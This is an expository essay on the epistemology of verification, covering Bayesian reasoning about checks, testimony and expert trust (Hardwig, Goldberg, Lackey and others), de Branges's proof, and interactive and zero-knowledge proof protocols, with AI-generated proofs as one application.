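# Whether confidence in a checked result depends on how the result was produced

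## The question, and how a check changes confidence

A check can establish that a result is correct without showing how anyone arrived at it. Philosophers of science, epistemologists and cryptographers have studied how much confidence such a check justifies by itself, and whether the source of the result should also affect that confidence. Here, the prover is the person, program or AI model that produces a claim and the material that supports it. The verifier is whoever decides whether to accept the claim, using their own checks.

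On 31 October 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole spoke to the American Mathematical Society in New York about factoring large numbers. As Oxford University Press (2015) tells the story, he went to the board without a word, worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1, multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 by hand, and sat down to applause when the two results matched. The silence is probably legend, since *Hunting Prime Numbers* attributes the tale to the popular writer E. T. Bell, whose anecdotes historians tend to distrust. *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (Cole, 1903) does explain his method, which used tables of quadratic remainders (the remainders left when square numbers are divided by the number in question).

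If Bell's account is accurate, a spectator would know nothing of Cole's search, which he reportedly said took "three years of Sundays". She could still redo the multiplication and would then know that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime. The product would be the same however Cole had found the factors.

This spectator has the argument, which is the multiplication, but not the process that found it. A colleague who missed the talk and heard only that the number is composite would have neither. Some cryptographic protocols likewise convince a verifier that a claim is true without revealing the proof. A verifier can also lack an understanding of why the result is true. The multiplication doesn't provide this, since it doesn't explain why 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite while 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime.

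Philosophers call a process opaque when the verifier cannot survey or make sense of its steps. The idea goes back to Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of computer simulation. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applies it to neural networks, calling a process opaque when a scientist cannot know all the factors that bear on whether it justifies a claim. *Grounds for trust* (2019) makes the definition relative to a person and a time, so a circuit may be opaque to a novice and clear to someone who already knows how its components work. Access alone does not remove opacity, since, as Duede points out, anyone with the file can inspect every weight in a neural network and still be unable to say what rule the network has learned. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, remarks that human minds are often opaque to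 each other in the same sense. When a process is opaque, the verifier usually cannot reconstruct the result, that is, work out for themselves the reasoning by which the prover reached it.

Much of the argument about AI in mathematics during 2026 has been about understanding. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) observes that people can now produce correct work at scale without going through the process that used to generate understanding. In a lecture quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao proposed that mathematicians should regard a proof as incomplete if nobody can explain it well, even if it has been formally verified. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) raises the more radical possibility that correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have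 epistemic value. These may all be good points about what mathematics is for, but they do not settle how confident anyone should be that a given theorem is true. A person can agree with Tao that an unexplained proof is unfinished and still have no doubt that the theorem is true.

### Two answers and an old distinction

One answer is that the check alone justifies belief. Kang and Kim (2026) state this view for formal proofs in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*. A statistical model proposes candidate proofs, and a checker, a program that mechanically tests whether a proof follows the rules, settles each one in a finite number of steps. Whether a string of symbols is a proof in a fixed formal system depends only on the string and the system, so an accepted candidate is a proof even if the model that proposed it is, in their phrase, a "lucky guesser". They also prove that failing to find a proof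 within a fixed search budget does not show that none exists, and that no improvement in the model changes this.

Duede extends the same answer to empirical and mathematical discovery with AI. His example comes from knot theory, where researchers suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity, the signature, from the geometric properties. Its accuracy was about 0.78, compared with 0.25 by chance. They then identified the three geometric inputs that the predictions depended on most and used them to formulate a conjecture that people could try to prove in the ordinary way. Duede argues that the network's opacity does no harm here because the mathematicians justify the final claim by different means from those that produced it. But when scientists treat the network's output as the finding itself, he says, the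 reasons for believing it lie inside the network, and opacity prevents scientists from evaluating them.

The opposing answer is that the prover's process must also be good. *Beyond transparency* (2025) treats a belief as justified by "being formed in the proper manner", and contrasts two ways of meeting that standard when an algorithm supplies the result. A verifier might trace the output to the algorithm's inner workings, or settle for reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified when the process that formed it tends to yield true beliefs. Either way, the case for believing the result depends partly on how it was produced.

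Defenders of the check-alone answer rely on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between the context of discovery and the context of justification. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he noted that actual thinking wanders and skips steps, and he held that the theory of knowledge studies a "rational reconstruction" instead, a chain of justifiable steps that can replace the real ones. His example was the difference between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how he presents it in public. Finding the theorem belongs to the context of discovery and presenting it to the context of justification, and Reichenbach confined epistemology to justification. Richardson, in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, stresses how public the context of justification was meant to be. Reichenbach kept using the English word "control" for it, apparently thinking of the German *kontrollieren*, which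 means to check.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Bacon and Newton both thought that a result was justified if a proper method of inquiry had produced it. The idea that a claim's merit does not depend on how someone reached it became widely accepted only in the nineteenth century. By the twentieth century, judging a claim by its origins had come to be called the "genetic fallacy", though Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, asks whether it is always a mistake.

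Some philosophers came to doubt the distinction between discovery and justification. N. R. Hanson argued that people have reasons for proposing a hypothesis, and that these reasons have their own logic. Thomas Kuhn held that scientists need judgments of plausibility to choose between theories, although on the standard view such judgments seemed to be only aids to discovery. Arabatzis, in *On the inextricability of the context of discovery*, argues that the two contexts cannot be separated at all. The version of the distinction that has survived best is a minimal one from Paul Hoyningen-Huene, which Aufrecht (2018) discusses in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*. It says that "How did someone come to accept this?" and "Is it justified?" are different questions. This is hard to deny, but it gives the check-alone answer less support than its defenders need, because the answer to one question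 can still be evidence for the answer to the other.

In *The Appraisal of Theories* (1990), the philosopher Wesley Salmon uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to answer Kuhn's rejection of the distinction between discovery and justification. He argues that Kuhn was right about plausibility but wrong about where it belongs. It is part of justification, because the theorem includes a hypothesis's plausibility before the test as an explicit term.

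### Bayes' rule for a check

Let T stand for "the claim is true" and A for "the check accepts the claim". Bayes' theorem gives P(T | A), the probability that the claim is true given that the check accepted it, as P(T) × P(A | T) ÷ P(A). The probability that the claim is false given acceptance has the same denominator. Divide one by the other, and P(A) cancels:

P(T | A) / P(not T | A) = [P(T) / P(not T)] × [P(A | T) / P(A | not T)]

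After a claim passes a check, the odds that it is true equal the odds before the check, times the chance that a true claim passes, divided by the chance that a false one passes. Salmon uses this ratio form to compare rival scientific theories, and here the rivals are the claim and its denial.

P(A | not T) is the false-acceptance rate, the probability that the check passes a false claim. Cryptographers call it the soundness error. A check is sound if it rejects false claims, except with a small stated probability, whatever the prover does. It is complete if it accepts true claims from honest provers, which means P(A | T) is at or near 1.

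If a prover's claims are true 1% of the time, and a check passes every true claim and 1 in 100 false ones, then out of 10,000 claims, all 100 true ones pass, and so do 99 of the 9,900 false ones. The verifier should therefore be about 50% confident in an accepted claim, up from 1% before the check. If the prover is right 90% of the time instead, the same check passes all 9,000 true claims and 10 of the 1,000 false ones, so confidence in an accepted claim should be about 99.9%.

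Passing a stricter check, with a false-acceptance rate of one in 2²⁰ (roughly one in a million), moves the odds for the 1% prover from 99 to 1 against to more than 10,000 to 1 in favour.

| Share of the prover's claims that are true | Confidence after a check that passes 1 false claim in 100 | Confidence after a check that passes 1 false claim in 2²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 99.99999% |
| 1% | 50% | 99.99% |
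| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 51% |

Each percentage is the share of accepted claims that are true, so it measures the combined reliability of the prover and the check. A reliabilist who counts the check as part of the belief-forming process can therefore accept every figure in the table. The remaining dispute is over how much of that reliability has to come from the prover.

### Where the prover comes in

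Facts about the prover can affect the odds assigned before the check. Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, proposes treating these odds as estimates of how often hypotheses of a given kind succeed, and he counts a hypothesis's origin among the relevant facts. Hypotheses from serious scientists have some real chance of being right, while those from cranks have almost none, and competent scientists working outside their own field get less credit than usual. On this reading, it is not a fallacy to ask who made a claim, but it would be a mistake to do so instead of checking it.

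The starting odds are hard to estimate for AI systems. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao described the models of that spring as achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Later models have done much better, but unreported failures make the odds hard to estimate for any prover. The verifier needs to know what share of the claims they receive are true. That share may be far higher than the prover's raw success rate if the prover discards most of its bad attempts before showing anyone. An outsider cannot tell whether it is higher without knowing what the prover discarded and how.

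Uncertainty about the starting odds often matters little, because under a strict enough check even crude estimates lead to nearly the same conclusion. Salmon calls this the "swamping of the priors". In the table, confidence in results from the 1% prover and the 90% prover differs widely under the weak check but hardly at all under the strong one. Salmon adds that the effect requires people to agree on the likelihoods, which here include the false-acceptance rate.

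The prover can also affect the false-acceptance rate. Imagine a referee who reads a tenth of a long proof closely and skims the rest. This may work tolerably well against an author who makes honest mistakes throughout, because an argument with one error probably has others. But an author who knows the referee's habits can put a single fatal gap in a part the referee will only skim. Suppose half of this author's false claims are accepted, compared with 1 in 100 of an ordinary author's. If 1% of the claims are true, acceptance now warrants only about 2% confidence, even though the referee does the same work for both authors.

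*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) compares two hypothetical papers with identical text, one written without AI and the other generated entirely by it. It suggests that the second loses a presumption of human engagement that readers used to grant without thinking. Since the text is the same, the papers are either both correct or both wrong, and once someone has checked every line, knowing who wrote it adds nothing to their confidence. But readers rarely check every line. How a paper was produced affects their confidence in the lines they skip, because there they rely on a guess about what kind of author would have written them.

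The remedy is a false-acceptance rate with an upper limit that holds for every prover, including a dishonest one who knows exactly how the check works. The verifier then doesn't need to know whether the prover is careless or dishonest. But the limit usually applies to a single attempt. If a check accepts false claims at a rate of one in 2²⁰, a prover who can submit the same false claim a million times, against fresh random tests each time, has a better than even chance of getting it accepted. The verifier's confidence also still depends on how likely the claim was to be true before the check. If the prover is right once in a million claims, a claim that passes this check has only a 51% chance of being true.

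For any prover who is sometimes right, the starting odds would be irrelevant only if the false-acceptance rate were exactly zero. Kang and Kim's idealised proof checker has a rate of zero. A real proof checker is software that may contain bugs, and it checks a formal statement, written in a language it can read, that may not match the claim in ordinary words.

If a check passes true and false claims at the same rate, its result doesn't change the odds that a claim is true. The verifier then has only the prover's track record to go on, just as if there had been no check.

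## An expert's word, with no check on the claim

Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never looked at the studies. They believe it because doctors say so, which philosophers call believing on testimony. A hearer who can't check the claim can examine only the speaker, so if facts about the source of a claim ever affect how confident we should be in it, they should do so here.

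*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) begins with a list of things Hardwig believes on the word of experts. He believes in relativity, for instance, though he struggled with first-year calculus and can't read the physics. He argues that such beliefs can be rational, because a hearer has good reasons to believe a claim if she has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. This holds even if she can't do the research herself, or judge or even understand the expert's evidence. If that made her belief irrational, Hardwig says, then the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would be, since each could examine only a tiny part of the evidence.

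Hardwig adds that the hearer's reasons are not evidence for the claim itself. The case for relativity doesn't get stronger when a layperson learns that physicists have one. This seems only half right, because Bayes' rule applies to an expert's assertion just as it does to a check. If an expert would assert a claim in 95% of the cases where it is true and 5% of those where it is false, a hearer who began at even odds should end up 95% confident, so the assertion looks like evidence in the ordinary sense. But it adds little for someone who already has the expert's evidence and can judge it. Hardwig foresees the objection and says most of his argument needs only the weaker point that the hearer's reasons depend on the expert's.

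Both percentages are facts about the expert. This may be why Hardwig thinks personal attacks on an expert are fairer from a layperson than from a colleague. A layperson can reasonably refuse to defer on the grounds that the expert is lying or has a stake in the answer. These grounds matter less among peers, who can test a biased colleague's arguments themselves.

Laypeople are bad at judging experts. Hardwig may suspect that his doctor is incompetent, but he would generally need to know what doctors know to find out. He can ask other doctors, but that only makes the chain of trust longer. When the best experts disagree, Hardwig thinks a layperson should suspend judgment if she can.

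### A paper with 99 authors

Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a paper in *Physical Review Letters* with 99 authors, on how often a beam of high-energy photons produces charmed particles. William Bugg, one of the 99, described the work to him. Making the equipment and improving the Stanford accelerator took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then went through more than two million pictures, measured 300,000 interesting events and found 47 that showed charm. One group of 40 people spent about 60 person-years on its third of the data.

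Many of the paper's 99 authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

Hardwig offers two answers to the question of who knows the result, and lets the reader choose. A person may be able to know something "vicariously", without having the evidence for it or fully understanding it. Or the team may know it even though no single member does, which preserves the old idea that a knower must have the evidence. The choice matters for the theory of knowledge, but it doesn't affect how much confidence a reader should have in the number.

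Hardwig later defended, in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), the principle that if one person knows that another knows something, then the first person knows it too. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, points out that this is close to trivial. Whatever anyone knows is true, so a reader who knows that Bugg knows the result can infer the result. The principle also gives trust no role. Kappel thinks Hardwig was really interested in teams whose members don't have enough evidence to know that their colleagues did their parts properly.

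Hardwig thinks that scientists often have to take an expert's word without checking the claim. He concludes that self-interest often fails to keep researchers honest, partly because colleagues catch cheats too rarely. The scientific community therefore has, he says, "no alternative to trust, including trust in the character of its members". Kappel treats this trust as a disposition to believe a source without first reasoning about whether to. He argues that it can produce knowledge if the person is choosy about sources and stops believing them when grounds for doubt turn up.

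### De Branges and the Bieberbach conjecture

The 1991 paper also has an example from mathematics, where trust might seem unnecessary because any competent reader can in principle check the proof. In 1916 Ludwig Bieberbach studied smooth, angle-preserving maps of the unit disc into the plane that never send two points to the same place. He conjectured that when such a map is written as z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + …, the size of the nth coefficient never exceeds n. Louis de Branges proved the conjecture, as Purdue University's *Purdue Professor Solves 68-Year-Old Math Problem* announced in 1984.

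*Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) recounts that the mathematicians who received de Branges's 385-page manuscript had not yet been able to verify it. According to ThatsMaths' *De Branges's Proof of the Bieberbach Conjecture* (2021), people doubted him at first because he had made earlier claims that turned out to be invalid. His argument depended on an inequality outside his specialty. Walter Gautschi, a colleague at Purdue, tested the inequality on a computer in a number of cases and then telephoned Richard Askey, who recognised it as one he and George Gasper had already proved.

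In the spring of 1984 de Branges took his proof to a seminar at the Steklov Institute in Leningrad. In *A proof of the Bieberbach conjecture* he credits E. G. Emel'ianov with confirming it first, and with finding a variant that let the seminar avoid the theory behind the proof. The seminar's work produced a fairly short proof, which later authors shortened further. The mathematical writer Steven Krantz called one version "wallet-sized".

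Someone who had only de Branges's word in early 1984 would have been right to doubt him, even though the theorem was true. His record was evidence, but the members of the Leningrad seminar didn't need it because they could go through the argument themselves. Mathematicians who had not gone through it still had only testimony, though they now had the seminar's word as well as his.

### Whether the speaker's process counts

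Suppose a competent, honest speaker tells Ann something true. Ben hears the same thing from a liar who wants to mislead him but has the facts wrong, and so tells the truth by accident. Nearly everyone agrees that Ann knows it and Ben does not. It is less clear whether Ben's belief is less justified than Ann's, since he may have listened just as carefully.

Sanford Goldberg argues in *Relying on Others* (2010) that it is. His argument is for reliabilists, who judge a belief by the process that formed it, and it runs roughly as follows:

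1. Some of these processes work on earlier beliefs. If someone guesses a date and then remembers it perfectly for ten years, her excellent memory doesn't make the belief justified. A reliabilist has to look back to the guess.
2. Testimony is similar. The hearer takes in a statement that came out of a process in the speaker's mind, and how often she ends up with the truth depends on how reliable that process was.
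3. So the process that a reliabilist should assess begins in the speaker's mind and only ends in the hearer's.

If Goldberg is right, a prover's reasoning is part of the verifier's justification even when the verifier knows nothing about it.

Most reliabilists consider only the hearer's own perception and judgment when assessing whether she is justified in believing what she is told. Malmgren, in a review of *Relying on Others*, thinks there is a perfectly good reason for this in the work of Alvin Goldman, who proposed reliabilism in 1979 and tied justification to how a person deals with the input that reaches her. Ben may have dealt with his input very well, watching for signs of lying and seeing none. Gerken (2012), in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, makes a related point about memory. Someone who remembers her own bad guess used an unreliable process when she made it,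 whereas someone who believes another person's bad guess need not have done anything unreliable.

Malmgren also thinks that Goldberg's view counts too much as part of a person's reasoning. Suppose she sees a man sprinting away from the beach and concludes that a tsunami is coming. The reliability of her belief depends on what the man saw and how he interpreted it, even though he hasn't told her anything. It would be odd to say that his eyesight was part of her reasoning, but she can't see how Goldberg would exclude it.

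Goldberg's best case is subtler than the case of the liar. A speaker who is almost always reliable glances once at a familiar object, in poor light and partly blocked from view, and identifies it correctly. The glance wasn't quite good enough to give her knowledge, and Goldberg says that a person who believes her doesn't know either. He argues that the hearer's belief must lack justification, because luck can't explain the missing knowledge here as it did with the liar. Gerken answers that if a hearer can be justified without knowing when the speaker is an undetectable liar, the same can be true when the speaker's glance was undetectably hasty. Malmgren isn't even sure that the hearer lacks knowledge.

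In an example from Frederick Schmitt, a doctor tests a patient thoroughly and tells him that he certainly has strep throat. In another version, the doctor only seems thorough and is really guessing, but the patient can't tell the difference. Schmitt's intuition is that the patient is equally justified in believing the diagnosis in both versions, and Goldberg disagrees. Gerken defends Schmitt by arguing that believing doctors about medicine is generally a reliable habit, and that one bad doctor doesn't change this.

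Much of this disagreement is over the word "justified". Suppose that doctors who diagnose strep throat are right 95% of the time, but this one is right 40% of the time. The patient, who knows only that he is talking to a doctor, should be 95% confident in the diagnosis, while an inspector who knows about the guessing should be 40% confident. Goldberg is right that the doctor's methods determine how often his patients end up with true beliefs, but a patient can't correct for something he has no way of finding out. He can ask how the doctor reached the diagnosis, though, and he should if the answer is easy to get and might lower his confidence from 95% to 40%.

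### What a hearer needs before believing

According to global reductionism, a hearer needs positive reasons to think that people's reports are generally reliable before she can justifiably believe what she is told. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a friend who says that he got a puppy. The hearer infers that he has a puppy from her reasons for thinking that reports are generally reliable. Her justification then comes from perception, memory and inference, and testimony is not a separate source of it.

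Tyler Burge rejects the demand in *Content Preservation* (1993). He thinks that hearers have an entitlement, a right to rely on a source without first having evidence that it is reliable. They may accept anything they understand that someone presents as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. His argument is that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and that one of the main jobs of reason is to present truths. He compares this to the use of memory in a long proof. A mathematician who uses line 3 when she gets to line 40 doesn't add a premise saying that her memory is good. She just uses line 3, and Burge thinks that a hearer can use what a speaker tells her in much the same way. (He later extended the entitlement to computers.)

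An obvious objection is that rational people also lie. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists lies, errors and ambiguity among the reasons a speaker's word alone seems to be such weak support. Burge replies that lying goes against the purpose of reason, even when it benefits the speaker, and that hearers don't have to rule it out before believing someone. Elizabeth Fricker calls trusting by default "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating", and wants the hearer to have grounds for thinking that the particular speaker is sincere and competent on the subject.

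Fricker's demand is easy to meet for the puppy and much harder for particle physics, where the hearer doesn't know what competence looks like. But she, Goldman and Jonathan Adler have all argued that laypeople have more to go on than Hardwig suggests. They can, for example, look for independent confirmation or ask how an expert's predictions turned out. In Goldman's example, someone who can't follow the astronomy can still check a predicted eclipse by looking up at the predicted time. But the eclipse prediction isn't the claim the layperson wants to rely on, and its success supports the astronomer's other claims only if the methods behind them are about as good.

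In practice Burge and Fricker will often agree on whether to believe a speaker. When the speaker stands to gain from a false claim, the hearer usually has a reason to hold back, which Burge allows for, and in a conversation between friends the hearer usually has the reasons to trust that Fricker requires. They disagree when the hearer knows almost nothing about the source.

### Reliable statements from odd sources

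Jennifer Lackey argues in *Learning from Words* (2008) that people can gain knowledge from a speaker who lacks it. She imagines Stella, a devout creationist who teaches in a primary school. Stella knows that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly favours evolution, and she thinks a teacher's duty is to present what the evidence supports. She prepares from good library books and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her, and Lackey says they now know it, although Stella neither knows nor believes it.

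Someone could reply that Stella merely relays knowledge from the scientists behind the library books. Another of Lackey's cases is harder to explain that way. Injury and surgery have left a woman called Bertha with two faults that cancel out. When she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse, and when she believes she has seen a horse, she lies and says it was a deer. Her statements about wild animals are therefore nearly always true, although her beliefs about them are nearly always false. Lackey thinks that people can learn about animals from her, even though no one had that knowledge to pass on to them.

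If Lackey is right, the reliability of the statement is what matters, and the speaker's beliefs and sincerity are only clues to it. A hearer could then trust a prover that believes nothing it asserts. But how the statements are produced still matters, because Bertha is reliable only as long as her bad eyesight and her lying cancel out. If a surgeon fixed her eyesight and she kept lying, she would start getting animals wrong, and someone relying only on her excellent record would get no warning.

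A further question is whether a reliable source is enough when nobody knows that it is reliable. The best-known examples involve lone believers. In 1980 Laurence BonJour described Norman, a clairvoyant who is completely reliable about certain subjects but has no evidence for or against his having this power, or anyone's having it. One day Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York, and he is right. BonJour says that the belief is irrational because, from Norman's point of view, it is an accident that it is true. In 1990 Keith Lehrer imagined Mr Truetemp, whose surgeon has secretly put a device in his head that measures the temperature and produces accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp accepts the thought that it is 104 degrees without wondering where it came from. Lehrer says that Truetemp has a correct belief but no knowledge.

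Goldman defends reliabilism against the Norman case by arguing that Norman has reasons available for doubting that he is clairvoyant, and that ignoring them undermines his belief. But this concedes that what the believer has reason to think matters alongside reliability. Intuitions about such cases are also a bit unstable. Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg reported in 2008 that people were less willing to say that Truetemp knows the temperature just after reading a clear case of knowledge than just after reading a clear case of ignorance.

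Lackey gives a version for testimony. Sam sees an alien drop a book that seems to be a diary in English. According to the book, tigers have eaten some of the inhabitants of the alien's planet. The report is true and the writer is reliable, but Sam knows nothing about these aliens. He can't tell whether they write fiction, or whether what looks like English means the same thing to them. Lackey thinks Sam would be unjustified in believing the diary, which counts against Burge's default. She holds that a hearer needs both a reliable statement and some positive reasons for accepting it.

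That seems right, but the positive reasons can be simple. Norman could write down his next hundred hunches about the President and check them against the newspapers. If they were all correct, he would have good reason to believe the next one, even though he still wouldn't know how his clairvoyance worked. His lack of a track record was a bigger problem than his ignorance of the process.

### When someone else has run the check

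Once a hearer can test the claim itself, a strict enough test can outweigh the claimant's poor record, as the Leningrad seminar's check of de Branges's proof did.

Most people who rely on a check have not run it. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) describe mathematicians citing published proofs that they haven't worked through, and call this "a form of knowledge by testimony". *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020) cites a "schism" among mathematicians over whether one should ever use a result without having understood its entire proof. It also discusses folk theorems, which mathematicians widely use and accept although the literature contains no clear source for them, so it's hard to say whose word anyone is taking.

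Before building on a proof they haven't checked themselves, many mathematicians want several experts to say that they have checked it, according to Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen in *The role of testimony in mathematics*. Each additional expert helps because different experts check in different ways. If three experts each have a 20% chance of missing a fatal error, and they miss things independently, the chance that all three miss it is less than 1%. But that chance could stay near 20% if they all skip the same "routine" lemma.

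A belief that rests on someone else's check still depends on testimony, but the testimony is about something narrower. The hearer trusts the speaker's report that a particular test took place and that the theorem passed, rather than the speaker's word that the theorem is true. Such a report is usually easier to get right, and easier for a third person to check by repeating the test.

Relying on someone else's report limits what a strict check can achieve. Suppose a prover is right 1% of the time, and a verifier runs a check that passes a false claim with probability one in 2²⁰. If she runs the check herself, she should be 99.99% confident in a claim that passes. If she instead hears the result from someone who always reports a pass correctly but reports one failure in every thousand as a pass, her confidence should be about 91%. Making the check a million times stricter would barely help,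 since nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the reporter. A reader who believes a theorem because a company says its proof checker accepted it is in the same position, at least until she runs the checker herself.

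## A protocol that convinces without giving a reason

People who want to check an expert's claim usually lack the expert's abilities. In the 1980s, cryptographers found a way to check some mathematical claims without those abilities. A verifier with an ordinary computer can question an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power and become almost certain that a claim is true without learning why.

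The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one can give exactly the lines of the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles each have six points and six lines, with two lines meeting at every point, but no renaming turns one into the other because the hexagon is in one piece. With thousands of points, a difference can be very hard to find.

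Anyone who knows a renaming that works can prove that two graphs are the same by writing it down. In 1991 nobody knew of a similarly short written proof that would work for every pair of different graphs. That year Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, described a protocol for convincing a verifier that two graphs differ. Each round goes like this:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
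2. She shuffles its labels at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph she started from.
4. If the answer is wrong, she rejects the claim.

There are 60 ways to draw a hexagon on six labelled points and 10 ways to draw two triangles. No drawing is both, so a prover with enough computing power can always tell which graph the verifier chose by coin flip. But if both graphs are hexagons with different labels, the shuffled copy is equally likely to be any of the 60 hexagons, whichever graph the verifier started from. The copy doesn't reveal which one she chose, so even the most powerful prover can only guess. Its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is one in 1,048,576.

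Vadhan (2007) points out in *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge* that the honest prover only sends the verifier what she already knows, because each correct answer is the result of her own coin toss. The answers convince her only because a prover would be very unlikely to keep getting them right if the graphs were the same.

### Completeness and soundness

The general definitions come from Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*. Let x be the input (here, a pair of graphs), L the set of inputs for which the claim is true, and |x| the length of x in bits. The verifier's running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of |x|, while the prover's has no limit. A protocol is an interactive proof system for L if the following hold for every number k and all long enough inputs:

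- Completeness: if x is in L and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − 1/|x|ᵏ.
- Soundness: if x is not in L, then whatever prover takes the honest one's place, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/|x|ᵏ.

The graph protocol meets both conditions if the number of rounds grows with the size of the graphs. A true claim from the honest prover always passes, and the chance of accepting a false one halves with every round.

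Completeness is about one prover, the honest one. Soundness covers every possible prover, including a liar who knows the verifier's procedure in full and can compute anything. Goldwasser and her co-authors remark that soundness depends only on the verifier's half of the protocol. She doesn't have to trust the prover or know what program it runs, and can rely on "the randomness of its own coin tosses". (Vadhan also describes a weaker kind of protocol, called an argument, which is sound only against provers with limited computing power.)

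In the graph protocol, the verifier must also keep her coin tosses secret, since a prover who saw them could pass every round with two identical graphs. László Babai independently invented a kind of protocol in which the prover sees every toss, and Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that any claim with a secret-coin protocol also has one of this kind. Even when the prover sees the tosses, he must not be able to predict one before the verifier makes it.

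Nobody knew how to remove the last one-in-a-million chance of error. Goldreich and colleagues cite a theorem that if a protocol never accepts a false claim, an ordinary short written proof could replace it, and no such proofs were known for pairs of different graphs.

Here too, the false-acceptance rate differs from the probability that an accepted claim is false. Suppose the verifier made the second graph herself by relabelling the first, so she knows that the two are the same. A prover who guesses will still get through all 20 rounds about once in a million attempts, which is the false-acceptance rate of one in 2²⁰. But when that happens, the probability that the accepted claim, that the graphs differ, is false is 100%.

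In less extreme cases, each correct answer doubles the odds that the graphs differ, because the honest prover is certain to answer correctly if they differ and has a 50% chance if they don't. A verifier who starts at a million to one against the graphs differing is at about even odds after 20 correct answers, and ten more bring the verifier's confidence to 99.9%. A reader of a finished proof can't ask more questions to become more confident.

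Each correct answer doubles the odds that the graphs differ, provided the prover would certainly pass if they did. A prover who always guesses is equally unlikely to pass 20 rounds whether or not the graphs differ, so a pass by such a prover is no evidence. If the verifier thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the prover can tell different graphs apart, and that otherwise it is guessing, then 20 correct answers multiply the odds by about a thousand rather than a million. Another ten rounds would raise the factor to about a million. The prover's ability therefore affects how much the verifier should learn from a pass, even though soundness holds whatever that ability is.

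### Zero knowledge and the simulator

A protocol is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff made this precise by requiring a simulator, an efficient program that generates transcripts of the conversation without any contact with the prover. If no efficient test can distinguish these from real transcripts when the claim is true, the real conversation can't have given the verifier anything useful that she couldn't have computed alone.

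The simulator for the graph protocol tosses a coin to choose a graph, shuffles that graph, and writes down the result of the toss as the prover's answer. When the graphs differ, its transcripts have exactly the same probabilities as those of a real conversation.

This works only for a verifier who follows the rules. Suppose a dishonest verifier has a third graph that she knows is a relabelling of one of the other two, but she doesn't know which one. She can send it in place of a shuffled copy and learn which one it is from the prover's answer.

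Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson fix this by making the verifier show that she already knows the answer to her own question. With the question, she sends n² pairs of graphs, where n is the number of points. Each pair contains a shuffled copy of each original graph, in random order. The prover picks some of the pairs at random, and the verifier reveals how she shuffled both copies in each. For each of the other pairs, she reveals a relabelling between her question and one of the two copies. If she could do both for the same pair, she could trace her question back to one of the originals. A verifier who can't trace it back would therefore have to guess in advance which pairs the prover will pick. Because the copies are in random order, her answers don't reveal the coin toss.

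They also give a protocol for proving the opposite claim, that two graphs are the same, without revealing the relabelling that links them. In each round the prover sends a shuffled copy of one graph. The verifier tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs and asks for a relabelling between that graph and the copy. If the two graphs are the same, the prover can answer either question. If they differ, the copy can match only one of them, so the prover fails at least half the time. A simulator can guess which question is coming and prepare a copy for which it knows the answer. When it guesses wrong, it discards the round and tries again, so each round takes two tries on average.

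Goldreich and his co-authors proved that any claim with a short written proof has a zero-knowledge protocol, if there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They start from the problem of colouring the points of a graph with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Vadhan explains their protocol with locked boxes. The prover takes a valid colouring, swaps the three colours around at random, and locks the colour of each point in its own box. The verifier chooses a line, gets the keys to the boxes at its two ends, and checks that the colours differ. She sees only two different random colours, so she learns nothing about the rest of the colouring. If no valid colouring exists, at least one line must have the same colour at both ends, but in a graph with 1,000 lines she might have only one chance in 1,000 of picking it. She would then need about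 14,000 rounds to bring the false-acceptance rate below one in a million.

The statement that a theorem has a proof of at most a certain length can be translated into a colouring problem of this kind, so a mathematician could convince a colleague that she has a proof without showing him any of it.

### Why the record convinces nobody else

Suppose Vera runs 20 rounds of the protocol for two different graphs and then shows Tom the full record, with her coin tosses, the shuffled graphs and the prover's answers. If Tom has only this record, it shouldn't change his mind, because Vera could have produced it in a few minutes without a prover, even if the graphs were the same.

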